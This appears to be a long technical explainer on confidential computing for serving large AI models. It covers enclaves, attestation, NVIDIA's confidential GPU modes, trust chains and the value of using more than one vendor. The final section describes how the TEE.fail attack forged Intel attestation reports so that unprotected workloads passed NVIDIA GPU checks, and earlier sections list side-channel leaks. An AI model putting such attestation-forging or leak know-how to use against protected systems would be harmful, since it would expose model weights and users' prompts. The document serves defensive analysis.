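# Vendor Diversity in Confidential GPU Computing for Large Models

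## What makes an AI accelerator confidential, and what a second vendor would add

Large AI models run on accelerators, chips specialised for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a neural network's computation. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from NVIDIA; AMD, Google and Amazon make others. Many organisations rent these chips in someone else's data centre, where the administrator of a machine can ordinarily read everything in its memory. Confidential computing is a group of hardware features meant to hide the contents of a running machine from its administrator and let a remote customer check that they are hidden. A confidential accelerator is one that has these features itself.

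Vendor diversity means spreading a model over accelerators from more than one manufacturer, in the hope that a flaw in one company's protections will expose less. This sometimes works, but in the simplest arrangement each vendor's machines hold a full copy of the model, so adding a second vendor gives a thief two places to steal it from instead of one.

### The assets and the adversary

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes three parties to inference, the running of a trained model to answer a request. The model owner holds the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Users supply prompts and want only themselves and the model to see the prompts and replies. The service provider owns the hardware and wants to show the other two that it can't read the weights,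 prompts or replies. Weights matter beyond their commercial value because a thief with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which the white paper draws on, strongly recommends confidential computing for models with dangerous capabilities where it is available.

The adversary is whoever runs the machine, who may be a dishonest employee or an intruder who has taken over the administrator's accounts. The design has to hold even if this person controls the operating system, the network, the storage and the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones). Vendors start to qualify their claims when the adversary has physical access. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, count basic physical attacks, such as a probe on the wires between chips,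 among the threats that NVIDIA's protections should stop, but leave sophisticated physical attacks out of scope. This exclusion matters more against an operator who owns the building than against a remote hacker, because the operator can spend as long as he likes with the hardware.

Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or crossing a network, but not data in use, because a processor that multiplies a prompt by a weight needs both numbers in readable form. Homomorphic encryption avoids this by letting a computer calculate on numbers it cannot read, and multi-party computation by letting several machines calculate jointly on data that none of them can read alone. *OTRO* (2026), a paper on leaks during tokenization, rates both as too slow for interactive serving. So the readable numbers have to exist somewhere, and the hardware has to block outside access to them.

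### Enclaves and attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is an area of a computer that the processor isolates so that the machine's operator cannot read its contents. It can also prove what software it runs. Even the operating system's kernel cannot read the enclave's memory, and the debugging features that would let an outsider step through a program do not work inside it. Intel's current version also detects corrupted or remapped memory, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

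Early enclaves held a single process, and their fixed size limit made them awkward for large programs. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) puts a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, inside the CPU's TEE. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. *OTRO* notes that a CVM can use terabytes of memory. This capacity suits models with hundreds of billions of weights.

An adversary could easily write a program that falsely identifies itself as an enclave, so a remote party needs proof. That proof relies on a root of trust, a key or circuit that the manufacturer builds into the chip and that the machine's owner cannot change. As the machine starts, the hardware records a measurement of the software it loads, which is a cryptographic hash, or short fingerprint, that changes if the software does. Attestation is the hardware's signed statement of what it is and what software it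 has loaded. The remote party checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and the fingerprints against a list of expected values, and only then sends secrets.

Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is harmless. An enclave that copies every prompt to a log can still produce a valid attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want all parties to be able to inspect the enclave's source code, and anyone to be able to repeat the build and get the identical binary. The code can be public because it contains no secrets, which are supplied later.

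### One request from start to finish

Before serving users, the developer encrypts the weights and puts them in ordinary cloud storage. The provider can copy them but can't read them without the key unless the encryption is broken. A key management service holds the key. In the reference design of Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the enclave opens an encrypted channel to that service through the untrusted host. It generates a new public and private key pair and sends an attestation document that includes the public key. The service checks the document, encrypts the weight key so that only the private key can decrypt it, and returns it. The enclave can then decrypt the weights. If a confidential GPU does the computing, the CPU attests to the CVM and the GPU attests to itself. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, the GPU releases its session keys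 only after both attestations pass.

The user's software now goes through a similar exchange. It checks an attestation document from the enclave and encrypts the prompt to the public key it contains. The host forwards the encrypted prompt but cannot decrypt it. Inside the CVM, the serving program decrypts the prompt, encrypts it again for the accelerator and sends it on. The accelerator decrypts it within its own protected memory and runs the model. The reply takes the same route back, encrypted first for the CVM and then for the user. Intermediate results also stay inside the CVM and the accelerator. These include the KV cache, which stores attention data for earlier tokens and might reveal a good deal about the conversation to an attacker.

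The key service is a weak point in this procedure. If it belongs to the cloud provider that also hosts the model, the provider can in principle bypass the release policy and decrypt the weights. Outdated enclave software is also a risk. When a flaw is found in one version, someone must withdraw that version's access to the key. Otherwise, an attacker can run the flawed version, obtain the key with an accurate attestation, and exploit the flaw to extract the weights.

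### Why the accelerator needs protection of its own

A CPU enclave does not extend to the accelerator, a separate device with its own memory that connects to the CPU over PCI Express (PCIe), the standard link between a processor and add-on cards. AMD (2023) explains in a white paper why this makes GPUs harder to protect than other devices. A disk or network card can carry data that the enclave has already encrypted, without decrypting it. A GPU computes on unencrypted data, so it must help protect that data by holding keys, decrypting what arrives and keeping the host out of the memory where it works.

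For accelerators without native protection, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a fallback that attaches the device to the CPU's enclave and blocks everyone else from the link. They call it "not airtight" because the data crosses to the device unencrypted. Accelerators with native protection come in two designs. In the first, the decryption keys exist only inside the accelerator, so the CPU forwards data it cannot read and needs no enclave. In the second, the data passes through a CPU enclave in readable form, so both enclaves must be secure. NVIDIA's confidential GPUs use the second design, so their security depends heavily on Intel and AMD CPUs.

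Moving data between the CPU and GPU enclaves takes extra steps. A CVM divides its memory into a private part and a shared part that outsiders can read. By default, the CPU treats every device as untrusted, like the host, so the GPU cannot access private memory. Data must instead be copied from private memory to a bounce buffer in shared memory, and from there to the GPU, as *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) describes. Because the host can read the bounce buffer, the data in it must be encrypted, so each transfer requires an extra copy as well as encryption and decryption. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) identified these transfers, together with a delay whenever the GPU starts a new piece of work, as the main overhead of the confidential GPUs available at the time.

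Two open standards remove the detour. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) lets a CVM admit a device into its protected area, and Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts the PCIe link to that device. In AMD's sequence, a security module in the CPU opens an authenticated channel to a matching module in the device, and the two agree on keys for the link. The device then locks its configuration so the host cannot alter it during the CVM's checks. The CVM reads the device's certificates, which identify the maker, then a signed report on its firmware and settings, and then a description of how its registers map into memory. If these pass, the CVM allows the device to read and write private memory directly. Only the two ends of the link hold the keys, so a switch or probe between them cannot read the traffic or alter it without detection.

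The CPU, the accelerator and any switch between them must all support these standards, and support has come slowly. *PCI/TSM* (Williams, 2025), a set of Linux kernel patches dated 31 October 2025, starts with link encryption on the host's side and leaves the CVM's acceptance of devices, direct access to private memory and device attestation to later phases.

### Trust chains

A deployment's trust chain consists of everything that must be sound for the deployment to be confidential. In practice, this means the accelerator, the CPU enclave, the service that verifies attestation and, where the customer has to take the operator's word for something, the operator. Two trust chains are disjoint if they share no component whose failure would break both.

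Comparing the lists for two deployments shows whether they have an entry in common. Suppose a company runs one copy of its model on NVIDIA GPUs and another on AMD accelerators, both in servers with AMD CPUs. The accelerators come from different makers, but AMD's CPU enclave, SEV-SNP, is on both lists, so one flaw in it could compromise both deployments. NVIDIA's GPUs also work with Intel's TDX, so moving them to Intel servers would remove SEV-SNP from that deployment's list. The company would then have to check whether the same party verifies the attestations or holds the keys for both deployments.

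Shared standards are easier to overlook. The CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) reports three flaws in the standard that could let an attacker with access to the link make the receiver accept stale or incorrect data. Because the flaws were in the specification, they affected more than one company. The notice lists AMD and Intel as affected, NVIDIA as not affected, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft as unknown. The flaws were mild, since they concern the integrity of the data more than its secrecy, and AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* scores one of them at 1.8 on a ten-point scale. A more serious error in the same specification would have affected both Intel's and AMD's chains.

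No two chains are completely independent, because they all rely on the same few encryption and hashing algorithms, and often on the same serving software inside the enclave. The value of a second chain depends on whether its hardware, verification service and operator differ from the first's, and on how likely the dependencies they still share are to fail.

### When a second chain helps

There are three ways to use two vendors. Replication runs the whole model separately on each vendor's hardware, and each request goes to one of them. A layer split places some of the model's layers on one vendor's hardware and the rest on the other's, so every request passes through both. Secret-shared inference gives each vendor's hardware random-looking shares of the weights and prompts to compute on, so neither machine holds the readable numbers.

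Two machines can hold the number 37 as secret shares, with one storing a random number below 100, say 82, and the other storing 55. The shares add up to 137, which leaves a remainder of 37 when divided by 100. Either share alone fits every possible secret equally well. The machines can add shared numbers without communicating, but each multiplication takes a round of messages, and running a language model consists largely of multiplications.

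A second vendor improves secrecy only if an attacker must break both vendors' protections. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe *TeeDAO*, a system that spreads secrets over enclaves from several makers. They point out that if every enclave stores the same readable secret, breaking any one of them reveals it. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a policy blog post, elsiejang1 writes that when AI developers deploy on several kinds of chip, their weights are only as secure as the least secure chip that holds them.

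Suppose each chain has a 5% chance of breaking over some period, and the breaks are independent. Under replication, the chance that at least one chain breaks and exposes the requests it serves is 1 − (0.95 × 0.95), or 9.75%. If the attacker needs to break both chains, the chance of exposure is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%.

| Arrangement | Chance that the complete weights leak | Chance that some users' text leaks |
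|---|---|---|
| One vendor | 5% | 5% |
| Replication on two vendors | 9.75% | 9.75% |
| Layer split | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Secret-shared inference | 0.25% | 0.25% |

The layer split protects the weights far better than it protects users' conversations. A thief who breaks one chain gets only that chain's layers, which is still a loss but not a working model. But the hardware with the first layers receives the prompt and each token of the reply as the model generates it, and the hardware with the last layers produces the reply. A break on either side therefore exposes at least part of every conversation.

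The table understates the benefits of replication for prompts. If each vendor serves half the requests, the expected share of requests exposed is still 5%, as with one vendor, but the chance that all of them are exposed at once drops to 0.25%. When researchers publish an attack on one vendor's chain, the operator can also move its traffic to the other while repairs go on. For weights, however, replication nearly doubles the risk, since an attacker needs only one copy.

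Some systems already protect small secrets in a way that forces an attacker to break every chain. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes one built for the messaging service Signal. It divides the secret that protects a user's backup among Intel enclaves in Microsoft's cloud, AMD enclaves in Google's and Nitro enclaves in Amazon's, and an attacker has to defeat all three at the same time. Recovering a key takes 365 milliseconds and users seldom need to do it, whereas a language model with its weights divided this way would have to compute on them for every token it produces.

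All of this arithmetic assumes that exploits for different makes of enclave are independent. Connell and colleagues explicitly assume that the odds of someone exploiting all the enclave types at once are low. Xu and colleagues assume that each make needs its own exploit. Their assumption has some historical support, since the published attacks on Intel's older enclaves and on AMD's mostly targeted different weaknesses. But that history shows only that an exploit for one make does not carry over to another, and a well-funded intelligence agency might have an exploit for each.

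Even an unlikely shared failure can greatly raise the chance that both chains break. Suppose a component on both lists has a 1% chance of failing, and each chain's total chance of breaking remains 5%. The chance that both break rises from 0.25% to about 1.2%, and the shared component accounts for most of that.

Connell and colleagues count breaks as simultaneous if they fall within the time it takes to notice a flaw and replace the affected enclaves. TeeDAO periodically replaces the shares, which makes previously stolen ones useless and gives an attacker less time. The layers of a finished model do not change, so an attacker who takes half of them this year and the other half two years later has the whole model. For a layer split, the 5% therefore has to cover the entire period in which the weights are worth stealing.

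## NVIDIA's confidential GPUs and the CPU enclave they depend on

The H100, from NVIDIA's Hopper generation, was the first commercial GPU with a confidential mode. The Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, came next, followed by Rubin. Every Hopper or Blackwell GPU on NVIDIA's support list needs a confidential virtual machine (CVM) on an Intel or AMD CPU, so the trust chain includes both NVIDIA and the CPU maker.

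Much of what outsiders know about the design comes from NVIDIA's own documents. Gu, Stephen and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University made the first in-depth independent study of it, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025). They added logging code to NVIDIA's kernel driver, the only open-source part of the system, and recorded what the driver exchanged with an H100.

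### Starting a confidential H100

The machine's operator turns on confidential mode, which takes effect when the GPU next resets. Because the operator is also the adversary, they could turn it off again or install old firmware with a known flaw. The start-up sequence has to prevent such tampering or make it visible to the customer.

The sequence begins with secure boot, in which each component checks the signature on the next one's firmware before running it. An H100 contains several small control processors besides the cores that do the arithmetic. The Foundation Security Processor starts first, after permanent code in the chip checks its firmware. On some boards, a security controller from another company, Microchip, also checks this firmware, so a flaw in only one of the checks should not let altered firmware through. The Foundation Security Processor then verifies and starts the GPU System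 Processor, which manages the GPU's resources. That processor starts SEC2, which NVIDIA designed specifically for confidential mode.

A valid signature shows only that the firmware came from NVIDIA, and an old version's signature stays valid after someone finds a vulnerability in it. The customer therefore needs to know which version is running, and attestation includes this information.

Before that, the NVIDIA driver inside the CVM opens an encrypted session with the GPU's firmware using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard for authenticating devices and setting up secure channels to them. The driver and the GPU perform a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, in which each sends a value computed from its own secret number. Both can calculate the same master key from this exchange, but an eavesdropper who records the values cannot. They then derive many separate keys from the master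 key. Gu and colleagues list 44, of which 32 belong to the eight copy engines, the circuits that move data in and out of the GPU. Each engine has different keys for each direction, and for programs and the operating system's kernel.

NVIDIA burns a private key into fuses on each GPU during manufacture. According to the company's July 2026 post *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, neither the host nor any software or firmware ever has access to this key. The GPU uses it to certify a second key, and signs its attestation reports with the second one.

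A verification program, which can run inside the CVM, checks the report as follows:

1. It collects five certificates that lead from the signing key back to NVIDIA's root certificate. Three of them, including the root, arrive through the driver, so the program replaces the root with its own copy in case someone has tampered with the driver.
2. It asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
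3. It requests the signed report, which contains 64 measurements, each a hash of a piece of firmware or a setting.
4. It downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of acceptable values for the installed driver and firmware, and compares each measurement with them.

If everything matches, the software in the CVM sets a "ready" flag on the GPU. Until then, the driver accepts no work. If someone clears the flag later, the driver fails to load until the whole virtual machine resets, according to NVIDIA's operations guide. The flag proves nothing to outsiders, however, because users can also set it by hand (NVIDIA, August 2025 release notes), so a careless tenant could skip the check. That tenant's customers need to see the attestation evidence itself.

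### Joining the two reports

A GPU report that passes verification proves that a genuine H100 with approved firmware and settings is present. The report covers only the GPU, not the machine at the other end of the encrypted session. An operator could attach the same GPU to an ordinary virtual machine whose memory they can read, and the report might look no different. The CPU must therefore sign a separate report identifying the virtual machine as a CVM and giving measurements of the software it loaded.

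One way to join the CPU and GPU reports is to have the CVM check the GPU. If the CPU measures the verification program along with the rest of the CVM's software, a remote customer can recognise the program in the CPU's report and rely on its result for the GPU. Another way is to send both reports to an outside service, such as the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which checks the GPU's report and the CPU's measurements together against reference values. A key service can then release the weight key to the CVM. Corvex (2026), a cloud company, uses Intel's verification service instead, and says that it attests both the Intel CPUs and the NVIDIA GPUs in its servers.

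Using Intel as the verifier still requires trusting NVIDIA, because only NVIDIA can provide the expected measurements for its closed firmware. Neither Intel's verifier nor NVIDIA's protects against a false report from a compromised CPU, which is how the TEE.fail attack on CPUs extended to NVIDIA's GPU attestation.

### Where the data is encrypted and where it is only fenced off

The CPU encrypts a confidential virtual machine's (CVM's) private memory with a key it generates for that CVM alone. Data on its way to the GPU is also encrypted, both in the bounce buffer and on the PCIe link. Inside the GPU, the weights, prompts and KV cache are unencrypted in high-bandwidth memory, which is in the same package as the GPU's processor.

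The GPU protects this memory by access control. It sets aside a Compute Protected Region, which Gu and colleagues say can cover about 90% of the memory, or 72 GB of the 80 GB on the H100s they tested. A firewall blocks the host from directly reading or writing the region. Once a compute engine has used the region, the hardware stops it from accessing memory outside, so a program cannot write readable data to the unprotected remainder. The copy engines encrypt data leaving the region, and decrypt and check data entering it.

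To get around the access control, a thief would have to open the chip's package and probe the connections between the processor and its memory. Gu and colleagues consider this highly impractical, and NVIDIA excludes such sophisticated physical attacks from its threat model. However, an operator with thousands of GPUs could afford to ruin many of them while practicing the attack.

NVIDIA takes a different approach with the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, whose memory is outside the processor's package. According to NVIDIA's release notes, this GPU encrypts its traffic to that memory.

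NVIDIA also has to close the paths that technicians use. Servers contain a management controller, a separate computer that can reach every component even when the operating system is down. In confidential mode, the GPU gives this controller only anonymous health information. The GPU also disables its hardware debugging port and its performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing. Developers who need the counters can use a development mode, but attestation fails in that mode, so a customer who checks the report will notice.

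When the tenant shuts down the CVM, SEC2 can reset the GPU, deleting the shared keys and wiping the memory before anyone outside can reach it. Otherwise the operator could reassign the GPU to another virtual machine and look for leftover data.

### Key rotation

The encryption on the PCIe link uses AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. AES-GCM combines each message with a number called an initialization vector, which must never repeat under the same key. It also attaches a tag that reveals any alteration. The receiver keeps its own count of the initialization vectors, so the tag check fails if an attacker records a valid message and sends it again.

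The supply of numbers for one key is finite, so the software should replace keys periodically. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's software supports automatic key rotation. But according to the release notes from the same month, August 2025, rotation did not work on Blackwell GPUs or in Hopper's multi-GPU mode. In the multi-GPU mode, an application would crash once it used up its numbers, and an attacker with administrator access could collect a large amount of text encrypted under one key and try to break the encryption. NVIDIA's workaround was to shut down the CVM and start it again, which creates new keys. A service meant to run for months would have to schedule these interruptions.

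### From one GPU to a rack

Hopper's original mode is single-GPU passthrough, in which one CVM has sole use of one GPU. A server can host several such CVMs. At one byte per weight, an 80 GB GPU can hold fewer than 80 billion weights, and the KV cache takes some of the space. Larger models must run across several GPUs, which constantly exchange partial results. NVIDIA's GPUs do this over NVLink, a fast direct connection, through switch chips called NVSwitches.

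Hopper's multi-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, assigns eight GPUs and four NVSwitches to a single CVM. It still encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs, but not traffic between the GPUs over NVLink. Anyone who tapped NVLink inside the server would see intermediate results that depend on both the prompts and the weights. Buyers might expect more from the word "protected", particularly since one of NVIDIA's stated goals is to defeat probes on connections such as PCIe. The risk is mainly from physical attacks, because the CVM controls the switches, which makes NVLink harder for the operator's software to reach. The mode works only in air-cooled servers with exactly this arrangement of eight GPUs.

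Blackwell closes the gap by encrypting NVLink for up to eight GPUs in one CVM. Nertney and Mandakolathur described this in August 2025, but that month's release notes listed support for only one Blackwell GPU per CVM. In March 2026, Corvex announced a production deployment with encrypted NVLink on eight-GPU HGX B200 servers. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for Confidential Containers 1.0.0, a 2026 package for running confidential workloads under the Kubernetes management software, list multi-GPU support for the B200. NVIDIA's July 2026 post also lists the newer B300, which the Confidential Containers notes do not.

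Blackwell GPUs can also use TDISP and IDE in place of the bounce buffer if the CPU and NVIDIA's firmware and driver support them. The August 2025 white paper describes this as an option in one place and as a future feature in another, and the release notes listed only bounce buffers. In July 2026, NVIDIA still listed slower transfers between the CPU and GPU as a drawback of confidential mode. Direct access may therefore not work on a given server even if the GPU is capable of it.

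Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 of NVIDIA's own Vera CPUs, extends encryption to all the connections between its processors. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA announced it at CES 2026 and describes it as the first platform to provide confidential computing across the CPUs, GPUs and NVLink of a whole rack. Some of the largest models don't fit in an eight-GPU CVM, but with rack-wide encryption they could in principle run on all 72 GPUs without sending unencrypted data between them.

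| Mode | GPUs working together | CPU–GPU traffic | GPU–GPU traffic | Status in NVIDIA's 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | 1 | Encrypted, through a bounce buffer | None | Supported |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | 8 | Encrypted, through a bounce buffer | Unencrypted | Supported |
| Blackwell B200, single GPU | 1 | Encrypted, through a bounce buffer | None | Supported |
| Blackwell B200, multi-GPU | Up to 8 | Encrypted, with TDISP possible on suitable systems | Encrypted | Supported |
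| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | 1 | Encrypted, through a bounce buffer | None | Supported |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Encrypted | Encrypted | Not listed |

NVIDIA's support for a confidential configuration doesn't mean customers can rent it. IT-Online's *Nvidid, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026) reported in April that Google Cloud was previewing confidential virtual machines with the RTX PRO 6000, which NVIDIA supports only one at a time. The same announcement included Google's first Vera Rubin machines but did not describe them as confidential. These are bare-metal instances, meaning the customer rents the physical computer without a hypervisor. According to NVIDIA, Apple has also chosen NVIDIA's confidential GPUs for part of its Private Cloud Compute service, on Google Cloud.

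### What outside researchers could and could not verify

Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading every address in a 16 MB window through which the host normally controls an H100, once with confidential mode off and once with it on. Each pass made about 4.2 million reads. With the mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a nonzero value, and most of the rest returned an error. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, and only 1,042 locations (0.02%) returned a nonzero value. The firewall therefore hides nearly all the registers, but the researchers couldn't find out what the remaining ones do because NVIDIA doesn't publish their functions.

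They also found that the driver and the GPU leave some information about their messages unencrypted. The driver's commands wait in a queue in shared memory. The commands are encrypted, but the headers and a table of the queue's addresses are not. The table's first entry is its own address, so an attacker can find the queue by searching memory for a page that begins with its own address, then watch how many commands arrive and when. For some messages, the number of elements in the header is enough to guess the type of command with high accuracy.

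Transfer times also leak information. The researchers recorded 4,394 transfers between the CPU and the GPU System Processor, and those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or fewer. They recommended encrypting the message headers and either making transfers take constant time or adding random delays, and they reported all their findings to NVIDIA. The leaks they demonstrated reveal patterns of activity. They did not recover prompts or weights this way, but similar patterns have helped attackers against other systems.

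Gu and colleagues had to make educated guesses about the parts of the system that run on closed software. They could intercept the encryption calls made by CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on its GPUs, and match the keys to those the driver had derived. But they couldn't see how CUDA protects the launch of a program on the GPU, which every inference request depends on. They also couldn't establish how SEC2's firmware gets into the chip or how the GPU checks it. NVIDIA's patents and one of its presentations differ on which processor writes the attestation report. Gu and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect security, since both processors are inside the trusted part of the GPU. They tested only one H100 at a time, so their results don't cover Protected PCIe or Blackwell's encrypted NVLink.

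Closed firmware also limits what attestation can achieve. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend inspecting and rebuilding enclave code, but a customer can't do this with the GPU's firmware and can only compare its hash with the one NVIDIA publishes. A match proves that the firmware is the version NVIDIA approved, but the customer has to trust NVIDIA about what that version does.

### The supported CPUs and the Grace Blackwell gap

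The 2026 release notes for Confidential Containers list AMD's Milan (EPYC 7xx3) and Genoa (EPYC 9xx4) CPUs with SEV-SNP, and Intel's Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids (fifth- and sixth-generation Xeon Scalable) with TDX. All four CPU families need Ubuntu 25.10 with Linux kernel 6.17 or later. During early access, NVIDIA's *Platform Support* page covered only AMD CPUs and single GPUs.

The list omits older Intel and AMD CPUs, AMD's EPYC processors after Genoa, and all Arm-based CPUs. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* also requires all the GPUs in a server to be in confidential mode and belong to one confidential virtual machine, so a company cannot split a server's GPUs between confidential and ordinary work.

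The software has limitations that matter for large deployments. In the August 2025 release, confidential mode was incompatible with GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card move data directly to and from a GPU's memory. Without it, data travelling between servers has to pass through the CPU's memory. Protected PCIe also worked with only one communication library, NVIDIA's NCCL.

The most important omission from NVIDIA's table of supported platforms is Grace Blackwell, which combines Blackwell GPUs with Grace, NVIDIA's Arm-based CPU. The table includes neither the Grace CPU nor the GB200 NVL72 and GB300 NVL72 racks, which each contain 72 GPUs and 36 Grace CPUs. Google rents out machines based on both racks. In *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, an October 2025 exchange on NVIDIA's developer forum, a customer learned that the DGX Spark, a small Grace Blackwell system, has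 no confidential computing. The customer asked whether the full-size GB200 also lacked it, and was told that the limitation was specific to the smaller chip. This suggests that the racks have the necessary hardware, but doesn't confirm that NVIDIA supports the feature on them.

NVIDIA's Confidential Computing home page now covers its CPUs as well as its GPUs. It also describes a deployment for AI developers that rent dedicated machines, in which the developer controls the host and all its software, and the hardware's owner stays outside the trusted area while the software runs. Super Protocol (2026), a third party that publishes a compatibility list, describes a similar arrangement under the name Confidential Bare Metal. It lists the GB200 and GB300 racks as "expected" to support it, and dates NVIDIA's announcement to 21 October 2026. NVIDIA's support table does not confirm this, so a buyer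 would need to check with NVIDIA before choosing a rack on the basis of this entry.

Even if the mode arrives, its protection will differ from that of a CVM, whose enclave keeps out the host's administrators, whoever employs them. NVIDIA says that when the tenant controls the whole host, the tenant's own administrators and host software remain trusted. An AI developer could use such a rack to keep its weights from the owner of the data centre, but the developer's users would have no hardware guarantee that its staff can't read their prompts. According to Super Protocol, the developer would also have to secure the entire operating system itself, and more trusted software leaves more room for mistakes.

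### How Vera Rubin changes the dependency

NVIDIA makes both the GPUs and the CPUs in a Vera Rubin NVL72. This removes Intel and AMD from the trust chain, but users must still trust the CPU's protections because the CPU still handles readable data. Suppose an Intel CPU enclave has a 3% chance of being broken over some period and an NVIDIA GPU has a 2% chance. If the breaks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.97 × 0.98), or about 4.9%. Replacing the Intel CPU with an equally secure NVIDIA CPU leaves this figure unchanged.

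If a shared weakness made the two NVIDIA components fail together, the chance of exposure would fall slightly, because breaking either one is enough to expose the data and overlapping failures leave fewer occasions when something fails. A common manufacturer is therefore not a disadvantage within a single chain, provided that its CPU is as secure as the one it replaces. That is hard to judge. Researchers have attacked Intel's and AMD's enclaves for years, and the two companies have repaired many of the flaws the researchers found. NVIDIA's CPU enclave has no comparable record, and outside scrutiny can be difficult, as it is with the H100's closed firmware.

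Vera Rubin also reduces the number of companies that could defeat the protections on their own. With an Intel CPU and an NVIDIA GPU, a dishonest insider with access to either company's signing keys might be enough. With Vera Rubin, only NVIDIA's keys matter, but no second company contributes independent evidence. NVIDIA makes both processors, runs a verification service and publishes the reference values. According to NVIDIA, its BlueField-4 processors also run the software that keeps customers' networks apart in its design for shared bare-metal systems. One mistake in how NVIDIA manages its keys could undermine most of these functions at once.

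A company that wants two disjoint trust chains could pair a Vera Rubin rack with AMD accelerators that use AMD CPUs. The two systems would share no CPU enclave, though the same is already true if the NVIDIA system is a server with Intel CPUs. Pairing the rack with Blackwell servers that use Intel CPUs would not give usefully disjoint chains, because both systems would depend on NVIDIA's GPU design, its firmware signing and probably its verification service.

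Some Rubin systems will still use a non-NVIDIA CPU. Super Protocol lists the DGX Rubin NVL8, a server with eight Rubin GPUs, as having two Intel Xeon processors. A company that buys this server would still depend on Intel, and would have to include Intel's CPU enclave when comparing the server's trust chain with another.

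## How the TEE.fail attack on CPUs reached NVIDIA's GPU attestation

On 28 October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the CPU enclaves that NVIDIA's confidential GPUs depend on. It requires physical access to a server and control of its operating system, and the server's operator has both. By breaking the CPU's half of the attestation, the researchers could run AI workloads outside any enclave and still pass NVIDIA's attestation, without extracting any keys from a GPU.

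### What the researchers obtained

Each Intel server CPU has an Intel-certified key that certifies the keys the CPU uses to sign attestation reports. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes recovering this key from a server with fifth-generation Xeon CPUs whose status was "UpToDate", Intel's highest trust level. With the key, the researchers could sign reports with any contents, both for TDX and for SGX, Intel's older enclave for single programs. One forged report with nonsensical measurements still passed at the highest level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post from the first half of 2026 by an engineer at Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses enclaves.

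A thief who has one such key can use it on any computer. Even a machine with another manufacturer's CPU could then pass for an Intel enclave (Goodin, 2025, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*).

AMD's newest version of SEV-SNP, on its Zen 5 CPUs, hides the encrypted memory of a confidential virtual machine (CVM) from the hypervisor, but this doesn't stop someone with physical access. Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from a widely used cryptographic library running inside a CVM. The Hacker News (2025) quotes them as having obtained attestation keys "in some cases", but the keys they describe obtaining are all Intel's, and they do not report forging an AMD attestation.

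For the GPU test, the researchers used dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running applications inside Intel CVMs. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Two dstack applications, one hosting programming notebooks and the other a chat interface for a language model, passed the GPU check while running with no protection. The researchers told users that the attack didn't require owning a GPU. They attacked copies of the systems they studied, so no real user's data was at risk.

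A user of such a chat service could verify the machine properly, see valid signatures from Intel and NVIDIA, and encrypt a prompt to the key in the attestation document, but the machine's operator could still read the prompt. Model developers have a similar problem, because a key service that releases the decryption key for model weights after checking an Intel report relies on the same Intel signature. The researchers did not try to steal model weights, but they showed that a malicious operator with a stolen Intel key could join BuilderNet, a network that assembles blocks for the Ethereum blockchain inside TDX, and obtain its configuration secrets.

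### Why a genuine GPU report did not help

A remote customer relies on the CPU's report for evidence that a genuine GPU is connected to a real CVM, because the program that checks the GPU runs inside that CVM. *C8s* (2026), which describes a system for running confidential workloads, therefore calls the CPU the "attestation trust anchor."

If the CPU's report is false, the verification program, the session and the GPU may not exist. According to Goodin, NVIDIA's attestation reports are not tied to a specific virtual machine, so an attacker can combine a real report from somebody else's GPU with a forged CPU report. The GPU's evidence is of little use to a remote customer without the CPU's, even though the two processors are separate hardware and Intel describes their enclaves as independent.

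The two reports can be joined more tightly by embedding one in the other. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra et al., 2026), written with Intel, describes a working Manifold Labs service in which anonymous owners rent out their servers. About every 72 minutes, each server must embed a new GPU attestation in a TDX report, so that the CPU's signature covers both. The report must also include a random number that the verifier has just chosen, which prevents an owner from reusing an old report.

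This stops someone from swapping in another GPU's report after an honest CPU has signed. An attacker who can sign for the CPU can still embed a borrowed GPU report in a forged CPU report before signing it. Patidar and colleagues assume an adversary who has full physical control of the server but cannot forge attestation signatures. TEE.fail showed that physical control can make such forgery possible. The service also ties each CVM to the network address from which it first attested, but a dishonest owner could forge reports from that address from the start.

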